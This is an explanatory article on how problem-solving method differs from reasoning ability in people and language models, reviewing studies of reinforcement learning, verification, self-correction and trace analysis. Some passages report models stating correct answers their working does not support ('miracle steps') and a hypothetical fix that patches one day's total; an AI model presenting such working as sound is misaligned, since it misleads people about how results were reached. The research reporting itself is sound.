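# Reasoning ability and problem-solving method in language models

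## What problem-solving method is and how it differs from reasoning ability

Problem-solving method is how a solver organises work on a problem: how they come to understand it, what they try and in what order, what they check, and when they change approach. Reasoning ability is how well a solver makes correct inferences and proposes good next steps. Psychologists and teachers of mathematics have long studied both in people. The distinction now matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, because a model can make strong inferences and reach correct answers while working in a disorderly way.

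Suppose an all-night shop's program adds up each day's sales, and the total for one day in October is too high. Two programmers, Tom and Mara, look into it. They know the same things about the language, the database and the shop. Tom remembers a rounding error from last year, so he rewrites the rounding code. The total is still wrong, so he rewrites the code again. Along the way he prints out the day's sales. Every sale between one and two in the morning appears twice, but he is looking at the pennies and doesn't notice. By evening the total is still too high.

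Mara first checks which days are wrong and finds only one, the Sunday the clocks went back. She can think of two explanations: the till stored some sales twice, or the program counted them twice because the hour after one o'clock occurs twice that night. She checks the database, which holds each sale once, so the program is at fault. She corrects it and reruns it for that Sunday, then for an ordinary day and for the Sunday in March when the clocks go forward, in case the correction has broken something.

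Nothing Mara did was beyond Tom. Had someone handed him the printout and asked why one hour appears twice, he would have answered at once. The two have the same reasoning ability and differ in method, and an examiner who put only short, separate questions to them would never find out. Method breaks down, roughly, into these working steps:

- representing the problem, which means settling what is given, what is wanted and what matters;
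- choosing an approach;
- planning, or putting actions into a workable order before taking them;
- dividing the problem into parts and finishing each part;
- searching among possible solutions;
- testing a guess against evidence that could show it to be wrong;
- process control, which means deciding whether to accept a step, check it, try another, go back or stop.

Process control draws on two kinds of judgement. Verification means checking whether a particular step or conclusion is correct. Monitoring means judging whether the work as a whole is on track and whether the approach should change. Tom verified his work by rerunning the program after every rewrite, but he never monitored whether his overall approach was working.

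### Terms for language models

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out extended working before it answers. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training adjusts the network to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The score can be an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right, or a process reward, which grades the steps leading to it.

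An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a terminal for running code, so that it can act, see the result and continue. The scaffold consists of the prompts, the tools and the program controlling the loop, which a developer puts around the model to make it an agent. A trace is the written record of the model's working, including any tool calls and their results. Researchers study method by reading traces, often with the help of a judge model, which is a language model that labels or grades another model's output.

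An agent's method can come from its scaffold as well as from the model. If the scaffold includes an instruction to write down three possible causes before editing any code, part of what looks like good method in the trace came from whoever wrote that instruction.

### How people work on problems

The best-known advice on method comes from the mathematician George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945). Pólya divided work on a mathematical problem into four phases: understand the problem, devise a plan, carry out the plan, and look back at the answer. He attached questions to these phases for the solver to ask, such as "Do you know a related problem?" and "Did you use all the data?" Ian Stewart writes in his foreword that Pólya was prompted to write the book because his students knew enough mathematics and understood the mechanics of using it, but could not direct their thinking productively.

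Stewart acknowledges that Pólya's advice has a mixed record. Coaches for the International Mathematics Olympiads concluded that students do not learn to solve problems by following it, and early AI programmers found that computers could not use it either. One reason is that the advice is much less specific than it looks. *Learning to think mathematically*, Alan Schoenfeld's 1992 review of research on mathematical thinking, illustrates this with the suggestion to examine special cases. For a sum of *n* terms, the useful cases are *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For a question about the roots of polynomials, those cases may not help, and polynomials that factor easily are more useful. A single piece of advice covers a dozen or more strategies, and a solver needs some knowledge of the field to choose among them, so method always depends partly on knowledge.

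Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote computer programs that imitated people solving puzzles, gave a more exact account. Their book *Human Problem Solving* describes the solver as searching a problem space. Each point in the space is a state of knowledge, meaning what the solver knows about the problem at that moment, and operators lead from one state to another. The solver repeatedly chooses which state to go on from and which operator to apply there. People often choose by finding a difference between the present state and the goal, then looking for an operator that reduces it. Simon and Newell called this means-ends analysis.

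One of Simon and Newell's puzzles shows how much the choices matter. The solver must replace each letter in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT with a digit to make the sum correct, given that D is 5. The nine remaining letters can be matched to the nine remaining digits in 9! = 362,880 ways, and by Simon and Newell's estimate, testing five a minute would take a month. Many people finish in ten minutes or less by working first on whichever column has the fewest possibilities left. The right-hand column is 5 + 5, so T is 0 and a 1 carries to the next column. Each new digit then narrows the possibilities in another column. This method determines six letters without trial and error, leaving only N, B and O to be matched to 6, 3 and 2.

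Some of the largest reductions in search come from how the solver represents the problem before searching. Simon and Newell ask how to arrange a knockout tennis tournament with 109 entrants so as to play the fewest matches. Searching through all the possible draws is hopeless, but a solver who notices that every match eliminates exactly one player sees that any draw takes 108 matches. The theory explains little about how a solver comes to notice this. Simon and Newell admitted that they had only fragmentary answers about where problem spaces come from, and four decades later Ohlsson (2012) still judged the theory central but seriously incomplete on that point.

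Both puzzles are well-structured because the start, the goal and the permitted moves are all clear, and anyone can check the answer. In an ill-structured problem some of these are missing. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* gives design as the typical case, where the starting point, the goal and the stages between are all incompletely specified. Finding out why the October total is wrong is a fairly well-structured problem, while deciding what the shop's owner should learn from a sales report is more ill-structured. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, thought the boundary vague and saw no reason why artificial intelligence should need new kinds of technique for ill-structured problems. The difference still matters for studying method, because an ill-structured problem has no answer key and the solver must decide on the goal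 as well as reach it. An observer therefore has to judge the work largely by how the solver went about it.

Representation also depends on what the solver knows. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike, putting blocks on inclined planes in one pile and rotating objects in another. The doctoral students grouped problems by the physical law behind the solution, such as conservation of energy, and took 45 seconds per problem, compared with 30 for the undergraduates. In a follow-up, the researchers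 used 20 new problems in which appearance and governing law varied separately. One novice sorted them by appearance, while a professor sorted them by law with a single exception.

These groups were very small. Mason and Singh set a similar task in three classes, using some of the original problems, and their findings in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* contrasted with the earlier ones. Comparing experts with novices also gives limited evidence about method, because the experts knew far more physics.

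Schoenfeld describes a mathematician who solved a difficult problem that most students did not, even though he began with fewer of the necessary facts and procedures readily accessible than most of them had. Schoenfeld had videotaped more than a hundred attempts by college and high-school students at unfamiliar problems. In roughly sixty per cent of them, the students read the problem, quickly picked a direction and kept to it "come hell or high water". One pair spent the full twenty minutes on an approach that was plainly getting nowhere, and afterwards could not say how it would have helped. The mathematician spent more than half his time making sense of the problem, commented aloud on his progress, followed up promising leads and dropped those that went nowhere.

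One mathematician is weak evidence, and years of training must have given him more than good habits. Schoenfeld's problem-solving course is better evidence, because it changed the habits of the same students. He went from group to group asking what exactly they were doing, why they were doing it and how it would help. At first they had no answers, and it took most of a semester before they were asking themselves these questions. He recorded one pair after the course who made two bad starts, the second of which took up eight and a half minutes of complicated calculation. Then one of them said that they were getting nowhere and should start again, and they soon found a solution. Schoenfeld cautions that success on such problems depends a good deal on luck and prior knowledge, but monitoring their progress left the pair time to try another approach.

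### Intelligence and method across many people

Intelligence only partly predicts how well people handle complicated tasks, which suggests that method is not simply intelligence at work. In psychological research on complex problem solving, a person typically has to work out how an unfamiliar simulated system behaves and then steer it towards a goal. Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, pooled 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of .433 between performance on such tasks and intelligence. That correlation is substantial, but squaring it shows that roughly a fifth of the variation in one score goes with variation in the other. The correlation depended on how researchers had measured complex problem solving, and it was strongest for the most recent kind of test. Method can't account for all the remaining variation,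 because unreliable tests lower any correlation and people differ in what they already know.

Keith Stanovich has argued for a related distinction between intelligence and rationality. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, define rationality as acting in ways that suit one's goals and beliefs, and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. In one well-known example they give, people are told that a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and that the bat costs £1 more than the ball, then asked the price of the ball. Many say 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The right answer is 5 pence. The sum is easy, yet large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong. They had the ability to check their first answer but did not use it, so their mistake was one of method.

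Other mistakes look similar but come from a gap in knowledge. Suppose that one person in a thousand has a virus, and that a test catches every case but also gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. When asked how likely it is that someone with a positive result has the virus, people most often answer 95 per cent. The correct answer is about 2 per cent, because testing a thousand people would produce about one true positive and fifty false alarms. Someone who has never learned to account for how rare a condition is will get this wrong however carefully they work. Stanovich and West distinguish such gaps in knowledge from failures to think a problem through, and the same distinction is necessary when interpreting a model's mistakes.

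Stanovich and West report correlations of about .20 to .35 between intelligence and performance on a range of tasks in probability and scientific reasoning. For myside bias, the habit of judging evidence in favour of one's own opinion, the correlation was close to zero. These figures come largely from university students, whose intelligence scores vary less than the public's, which makes correlations smaller. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) tested 331 people of widely varying ability. They estimated what several tests had in common, which removes much of the measurement error, and found a correlation of .54. This is much higher than Stanovich and West's figures but still well below 1, which makes it the best single reason to treat rationality and intelligence as distinct in people.

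Burgoyne and colleagues found a common ability behind some of their rationality tests but not all of them. Method may also be a collection of separate habits, so that a solver can have some and lack others. However, none of these tests measured method itself, and the human evidence that method differs from reasoning ability is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much they differ.

### What would count as a gap in a model

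Tom's case suggests how to look for the same thing in a language model. A tester first gives the model each step separately, asking what in the printout could make an hour appear twice, then which observation would distinguish two given explanations, then which explanation that observation supports. The tester then gives the model only the complaint about the October total. The model has a gap in method if it does as well as another solver on the separate steps but worse when it must organise them itself. It also has a gap if it reaches the right answer in a way that no one should rely on, such as by writing a program that subtracts the surplus from that one Sunday, which gives the correct total now but will be wrong again next October.

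A lower score on the whole task is not enough to show a gap. A solver who gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and never checks, will get through ten steps without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time, however well ordered the steps are. The fair comparison is with a solver who is equally accurate on the steps, or with the same model when someone else supplies the order. (A solver who verifies can beat the 60 per cent, and that advantage does belong to method.)

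Human habits are an uncertain standard for judging how a model solves problems. The chess players whom Simon and Newell discuss followed one line of play at a time and then went back to the starting position, because human short-term memory holds only a few items. A computer program without that limit could keep a list of promising positions and return to whichever looked best, and it searched more efficiently. Simon and Newell expected that a system with a different kind of memory might solve problems in different ways. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that models differ from people in how they monitor and control their reasoning, but this difference is a defect only where it makes a model's answers less accurate or its working less reliable.

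## Why a model that reasons well may still work badly

Solving a problem requires both proposing steps and deciding what to do with them, and a model can be good at one but poor at the other. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of the field around this division. In the survey, reasoning means proposing a next step or an interpretation, and process control means committing to that proposal, verifying it, branching, going back or abstaining from answering. Tom's first rewrite of the rounding code was a reasonable proposal, and his mistake was to stay committed to it.

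### Keeping track of the solution

To make these decisions well, a solver needs some idea of how the work stands. Cai and colleagues call this idea a belief, meaning a set of probabilities over the possible states of the solution, and they describe how a solver would revise it in two steps. For a finite list of possible states, the steps are:

$$P(s) = \sum_{r} T_a(r \to s)\, B(r)$$

$$B_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{L_a(e \mid s)\, P(s)}{\sum_{u} L_a(e \mid u)\, P(u)}$$

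The upper formula predicts the effect of an action, $a$, where $r$ is a state the solution might be in before the action and $s$ is a state it might be in afterwards. The solver's present belief in $r$ is $B(r)$, and the probability that the action takes the solution from $r$ to $s$ is $T_a(r \to s)$. Summing ($\sum$) the contributions of all the earlier states gives a provisional belief, $P(s)$.

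The lower formula updates the provisional belief using the evidence that the action produced, $e$, such as a test result. The solver multiplies the provisional belief by $L_a(e \mid s)$, the probability of that evidence if $s$ were the true state. It then divides by the sum of these products over every possible state, $u$, so that the new beliefs, $B_{\text{new}}(s)$, add up to 1.

Suppose Mara thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the till stored the sales twice and a 50 per cent chance that the program counted them twice. Looking in the database doesn't change which of these happened, so her provisional belief stays the same. She finds every sale stored once. Suppose the chance of finding this was 98 per cent if the program was at fault and 2 per cent if the till was, since she might have misread the table. Multiplying each belief by the matching chance gives 0.49 for the program and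 0.01 for the till, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 98 per cent for the program.

The solver then takes the action with the lowest expected loss given its beliefs. When the two explanations are equally likely, spending a minute checking the database is better than spending an afternoon rewriting code that may be correct.

Cai and colleagues offer this as a frame for analysis and state that current models do not explicitly represent such a belief or update it by this rule. The frame is useful because it separates failures that look alike in a final score: a solver may never look for evidence, may find it but not revise its belief, or may revise its belief but not change what it does.

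### How much control can add

In an invented example, a solver's first answer is correct 60 per cent of the time. The solver is then given up to three attempts and a check that never rejects a correct answer and catches 90 per cent of wrong ones. Each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of producing a correct answer, a 4 per cent chance of producing a wrong answer that the check accepts, and a 36 per cent chance of producing a wrong answer that it rejects, which leads to another attempt if any remain. The chance of success rises to 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.6 + 0.36² × 0.6, or about 89 per cent, even though the solver's proposals are no better than before.

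The gain depends on how accurate the check is. If the check catches only half the wrong answers, success falls to about 74 per cent. If it rejects half of all answers, right or wrong, success falls to about 53 per cent, which is worse than not checking.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, found signs of a similar division inside real models. They compared reasoning models with their base models, the networks as they were before reasoning training. For each reasoning model, they identified between 5 and 15 kinds of behaviour in its traces and found patterns of internal activity that trigger the same behaviours in the base model. The base model then wrote the solutions, while signals from the reasoning model determined which behaviour to trigger and when. For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, this hybrid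 recovered about 76 per cent of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and reasoning models, although the intervention affected only 5 to 12 per cent of the text. For models trained to imitate another model's traces, it recovered about 11 per cent.

The hybrid also used the reasoning model, which ran beside the base model and showed where their outputs would have differed. Even so, the result suggests that reinforcement learning mostly taught these models when to use abilities they already had.

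### Matching the remedy to the failure

The 89 per cent in the example depends on each attempt having an independent chance of success. Suppose instead that the solver always solves the same six problems in ten and always makes the same mistakes on the other four. Its success rate on a single attempt is still 60 per cent, but three attempts succeed no more often than one, however good the check.

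Cai and colleagues make this the basis of a diagnostic method. Errors that vary from attempt to attempt tend to cancel out when a solver takes many samples and chooses the commonest answer. An error that most samples share does not cancel, and the vote simply confirms it. Even partial overlap is costly. For an average over $K$ samples, each pair of which has correlation $\rho$, the number of independent samples that would be equally informative is $K / (1 + (K-1)\rho)$. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred samples are worth about two. The formula is only a rough guide for majority votes, but it shows why paying for more samples can achieve so little. The survey pairs other signs of failure with remedies in the same way:

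| What an observer sees | Remedy likely to help | Remedy likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every sample sets the problem up in the same wrong way | Restate the problem and plan again | A vote among more samples |
| Every sample makes the same slip in arithmetic | Run the calculation as a program | Longer written working |
| Answers vary, but the correct one keeps recurring | A vote among samples | One longer attempt |
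| An early choice rules out good approaches | Keep several approaches open | Checking the one approach chosen |

Some older results fit the pattern. Voting among samples raised the score of PaLM-540B, a 2022 model, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on school arithmetic problems but only from 79.0 to 80.7 per cent on common-sense questions. On arithmetic with large numbers, the Codex model scored 23.1 per cent with written working and 61.2 per cent when it wrote programs to do the sums. As Cai and colleagues acknowledge, neither comparison isolates the cause of the errors, and one sign of failure can have several causes. They therefore treat the pairings of failure and remedy as hypotheses, and propose testing them by giving the same amount of computing to the remedy that fits and to one that does not. If the matched remedy did no better, that would count against the diagnosis.

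### What outcome rewards leave untrained

Even if reinforcement learning can teach a model when to check its work or go back, it may still leave the model's method weak. One reason is that an outcome reward is the same for a right answer however the model reached it.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined correct answers from a small model trained on outcome rewards and catalogued the unsound reasoning behind them. Sometimes the model tested a rule on a few cases and concluded that it always held. Sometimes it made an unproved assumption that happened to be true. In what the paper calls miracle steps, the model's working did not lead to the correct result, but the model stated it anyway. Memorisation probably explains many of these steps. When the researchers made the model answer without any working, the right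 answer was among its 64 leading candidates for 83 per cent of the problems where its working had contained miracle steps, compared with 63 per cent of those where it had contained other flaws.

Larger models had the same fault. The researchers picked 32 problems that the small model had only ever solved by unsound methods. GPT-5 reached the right answer by an unsound method in 4 of 29 solutions, and o4-mini did so in 12 of 25. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary problems. Both models date from 2025.

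However, outcome rewards do favour sound working on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this for GRPO, a common training method, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. In GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose sound working leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and unsound working 30 per cent. If half the attempts are sound, the group averages 60 per cent, so sound attempts average 30 points above the group and unsound ones 30 points below. Training then makes sound working more common, even though it also rewards unsound attempts that reach the right answer.

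The proof assumes a large group of attempts and, more importantly, that sound working is more likely to succeed than unsound working. When a model can recall the answer, unsound working succeeds nearly as often, so the advantage shrinks. The proof also doesn't address wasted effort. Two sound routes that succeed equally often earn the same average reward, even if one repeats itself for ten pages.

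Outcome rewards also limit what a model practises. A program can mark answers only to problems that someone has already written and that have an answer, so the model seldom has to work out what the question should be or notice that it cannot be answered. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with versions of the same models trained only to follow instructions. Some of the questions were school mathematics problems with necessary information removed, and the prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and this gap was larger than in the instruction-following versions. They identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their traces but kept working instead of acting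 on it, which is a failure of control.

These were small and medium-sized models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The habit also seems to be trainable. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model rewarded for asking useful questions about programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. It asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, and the answers it received let an agent reach 88 per cent of the success rate the agent had with full descriptions. Such rewards take more effort to build because there is no single correct series of questions. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a judge model had to mark whether each turn of a conversation covered the missing points.

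### Whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions

Rewarding what already works may also leave a model with fewer approaches to fall back on. Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a large *k* shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and image problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the base version led by about 9 per cent on a mathematics test at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the model better at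 finding solutions it could already produce, but had left it unable to find some rarer ones.

Wen and colleagues replied that pass@k counts lucky answers, and that a base model gets more of them the more attempts it has. They used a judge model to count only the attempts with sound working, and by that count the trained model stayed ahead at every *k* up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had read some of the base model's working themselves, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems it solved and for 5 of 6 competition problems. Their evidence is direct but the sample is small, while Wen and colleagues' larger count depends on the judge model's accuracy. Programming should be a better test, since a program rarely passes every check by luck. Yue and colleagues saw the base models catch up there too, but Wen and colleagues cite another trained model that kept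 its lead on a programming test.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute narrowing to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further training on that problem cannot add to what the model can solve, but still concentrates it on the solutions it already produces most often. In their experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised accuracy on a single attempt from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

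Problems that a model fails on every attempt are hard to train on with GRPO in its usual form, because no attempt scores above the average and there is nothing to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first trained their models on a few worked solutions from a teacher model. Average pass@256 then rose to 9.8 points above the base models' average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

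Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, also gives a theoretical argument that some narrowing is unavoidable. The paper treats a model as choosing from a fixed set of strategies shared across many problems. The probabilities must add up to 1, so making one strategy more likely makes others less likely. If each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can, any gain in average accuracy must reduce the chance of solving some problem. If the loss falls on the hardest problems, the base model is sure to overtake the trained model at large *k*. The trade-off disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. The theorem also does not cover training that adds a new strategy, as training on a teacher's solutions might.

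Results from actual models are mixed. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a one-billion-parameter model as it trained on school arithmetic and found that pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), reinforcement learning slightly widened the range of problems a small agent could solve when each search depended on the result of the previous one, but not when the task was pure reasoning.

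On balance, narrowing is common in ordinary training on mathematics, but it depends on the problems and the training recipe. Narrowing matters for method because a solver needs alternatives when its first approach fails. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and search are most valuable on problems that a model solves only occasionally, and that a narrowed model can no longer solve some of these.

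### Weak ability, or a different way of working

Some of what looks like poor method may be insufficient ability. A model needs inference to recognise that an approach has failed, or to see which test would distinguish two explanations. If the solver in the invented example did its own checking, catching 90 per cent of wrong answers would also be an ability. On this view, stronger models will manage their work better without anyone teaching them method. They will also need less managing, since a solver that is right 95 per cent of the time can gain at most five percentage points from control. Cai and colleagues accept that models such as DeepSeek-R1 have learned to do some checking and revising through reinforcement learning, and that if training did this reliably, controls outside the model would become largely optional.

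Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models leave mistakes uncorrected because they cannot correct them or because they do not try. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own half-finished answer. Fourteen models without reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5 per cent less often, on average, when the error appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank this difference by 89.3 per cent, so the models had an ability they were not using. But these errors were planted, and some were trivial. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only about 4 to 11 per cent. Lack of ability may therefore be the main reason models leave real mistakes uncorrected.

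*AbstentionBench* (2025) gives some evidence against the idea that poor method goes away as models become more capable. Larger models were no better at declining to answer unanswerable questions, and reasoning training made models' answers more accurate but made the models worse at declining. This finding applies to the models of 2025. The ability explanation would gain support if newer models, without any training aimed at method, no longer did worse on whole tasks than on the separate steps. It would lose support if models that were equally accurate on the steps continued to differ widely on whole tasks.

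Another possibility is that models work differently from people but no less well. People plan carefully because their attempts are slow and their memory is short. A model can make a hundred attempts while a person makes one. If the attempts are independent and a perfect check identifies correct answers, even the solver that is right 60 per cent of the time will succeed within five tries 99 per cent of the time. Apparent floundering may therefore be a quick and effective search. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes models as solving complex problems by a process that resembles human step-by-step reasoning but differs from it. The work may also be more orderly than the trace suggests, because the trace need not show how the model reached its answer.

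This explanation would gain support if disorderly attempts at unfamiliar problems were as accurate as orderly ones and used similar amounts of compute, and if making them more orderly did not improve the results. It would lose support if a particular habit, such as ignoring a test result, was associated with failure across many attempts by the same model at the same problem, and if correcting the habit improved the results. The case for methods unlike a human's is strongest where a model can make many attempts without harm and a program can check the answers. It is much weaker for an agent whose mistakes may be hard to undo, such as deleting the wrong file, or for ill-structured problems, where no program can identify a good attempt among many.

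## How researchers measure method, and what a written trace can show

Because a final score cannot separate weak ability from weak method, researchers who study method have to vary the problem, inspect the working, or change part of the process and see what happens. Each design supports a different kind of conclusion:

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Make problems harder in controlled steps and record accuracy | The difficulty at which a model starts to fail | Which part of the work failed |
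| Compare each written step with a known procedure | Exactly which steps break the rules | Whether the model works the same way on ordinary problems |
| Have people or judge models label a trace | How often a habit appears, and whether it accompanies success | Whether the habit causes success, and whether the labels are right |
| Test one skill alone, such as finding the first error | Whether the model has the skill when someone asks for it | Whether it uses the skill unprompted |
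| Change one part of the process | Whether the change affects the result | What else the change altered |

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) combines controlled difficulty with a rule-based check. It uses iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems and records which quantities each answer depends on. One problem is to find how many organs a salt marsh contains, given statements about its manatees and their organs and an irrelevant one about walruses. The researchers trained small models from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, showing them only correct working with no unnecessary steps, then tested them on longer problems.

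Accuracy fell from 98.8 per cent at 15 operations to 58.0 per cent at 23, which on its own shows only that longer problems are harder. A check of the steps also found that, among correct answers, the share with invalid working rose from 0.5 to 31.6 per cent. In about half of those invalid traces, the format and arithmetic were correct but a step used a quantity that the problem did not call for, which a reader would notice only by comparing the trace with the problem. The 31.6 per cent includes some less serious cases, because the program could not parse almost half of the invalid traces, and the check rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if its value happens to be right.

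Ordinary problems come without a record of dependencies, so someone has to judge the steps. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level mathematics to mark the first faulty step in 3,400 solutions by 12 open models. The experts stopped at the first fault because later steps may follow correctly from a wrong premise. Even when the final answer was right, they found faulty steps in 3.5 per cent of solutions to school problems and 51.8 per cent of solutions to the hardest competition problems. The experts found the labelling difficult. On faulty solutions in the hardest set, the first three experts agreed less than half the time. The researchers discarded about 30 per cent of all solutions, mostly because no three of five experts gave the same label.

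Experts are slow and expensive, so large studies tend to use judge models. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* did this with its taxonomy of 28 elements of reasoning.

### Which habits accompany correct answers

Reasoning models write words like "wait" and "alternatively" far more often than other models do, which could be a sign of better method. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested whether the habits that reasoning training makes more common are the ones that accompany correct answers. They ran 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on six benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, specialist knowledge and visual puzzles. The models had 3 to 9 billion parameters; eight handled only text, and seven also handled images. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 traces for nine behaviours and seven kinds of failure, such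 as an invalid inference or a misread question.

The study defines two measures. Behavioral Lift is the difference in accuracy between traces that contain a behaviour, $b$, and traces that do not:

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

Recovery Rate is a model's accuracy on the traces in which the judge found at least one failure:

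$$\text{Recovery}(m) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{at least one failure in the trace of model } m)$$

For example, text models were right in 71.3 per cent of traces with self-correction and 58.9 per cent of those without, so self-correction has a Lift of 12.4 percentage points. The table gives six of the nine behaviours. The frequencies come from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, while Lift is calculated from all the text traces.

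| Behaviour | Reasoning models (%) | Other models (%) | Lift (points) | Same-question difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying suitable knowledge | 78.9 | 74.4 | +80.3 | +59.6 |
| Confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning | 66.1 | 67.9 | +79.6 | +30.5 |
| Noticing missing information | 52.6 | 36.8 | +52.7 | +18.7 |
| Self-correction | 54.6 | 12.5 | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Hypothesis testing | 42.8 | 12.8 | +1.0 | +4.8 |
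| Expressed uncertainty | 43.5 | 8.1 | −13.9 | +0.6 |

Reasoning models showed self-correction, hypothesis testing and expressed uncertainty at least three times as often as the other models, but these behaviors had the lowest Lift. Well-matched confidence had one of the highest Lift values, and reasoning models showed it no more often than the others did. The pattern was much the same in models that worked with images and in the visible answers of seven frontier models to 198 difficult science questions.

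Lift does not show that a behaviour causes success. Hard questions produce both doubt and wrong answers, which could by itself give expressed uncertainty a negative Lift. To remove this effect, Nyandwi and colleagues had one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, and compared attempts at the same problem with and without each behaviour (last column of the table). Expressed uncertainty no longer had a negative association with success, and self-correction's association with success was close to that of well-matched confidence. The main finding still holds for hypothesis testing and expressed uncertainty, which training made much more common although they had little connection with success. It holds less well for self-correction, at least in this model.

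Self-correction also matters more after a failure. Among traces with at least one failure, those containing self-correction ended in a correct answer 39 percentage points more often. On MATH-500, reasoning models had a Recovery Rate of 40.8 per cent, compared with 17.8 per cent for other models. On the logic benchmark LogiQA2, reasoning models had the lower rate, at 11.1 per cent compared with 24.5 per cent.

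Recovery Rate overstates how often models repair their mistakes. One of the seven failures is the lucky guess, defined as a correct answer with wrong or irrelevant reasoning. Every lucky guess counts as a recovery even though the model repaired nothing. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that lucky guesses made up about two-thirds of recoveries on MATH-500 for both groups of models. They may also explain the reversal on LogiQA2, where the reasoning models made lucky guesses in 4.4 per cent of their answers and the other models in 11.8 per cent.

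### How far to trust the judge

The label for well-matched confidence tracks correctness suspiciously closely. Text traces with this label were correct 99.6 per cent of the time, and only 0.6 per cent of incorrect traces received it. But a model that expresses uncertainty and then gets the problem wrong may be well calibrated, and 30.8 per cent of the incorrect traces expressed uncertainty, so more of them probably deserved the label. GPT-4o could see the correct answer while it was labelling, and knowing that an answer is wrong makes any confidence in it look misplaced.

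The calibration label depends on more than whether the answer was right. GPT-4o gave it to 95.9 per cent of traces with sound reasoning and only 3.4 per cent of lucky guesses, but GPT-4o also decided which traces were lucky guesses, so the two judgements are not independent. Better evidence comes from a simple classifier that read the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Among traces with correct answers, it could partly tell labelled from unlabelled ones, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The label therefore reflects something in the model's internal activity, but that could be the difficulty of the problem as easily as calibration.

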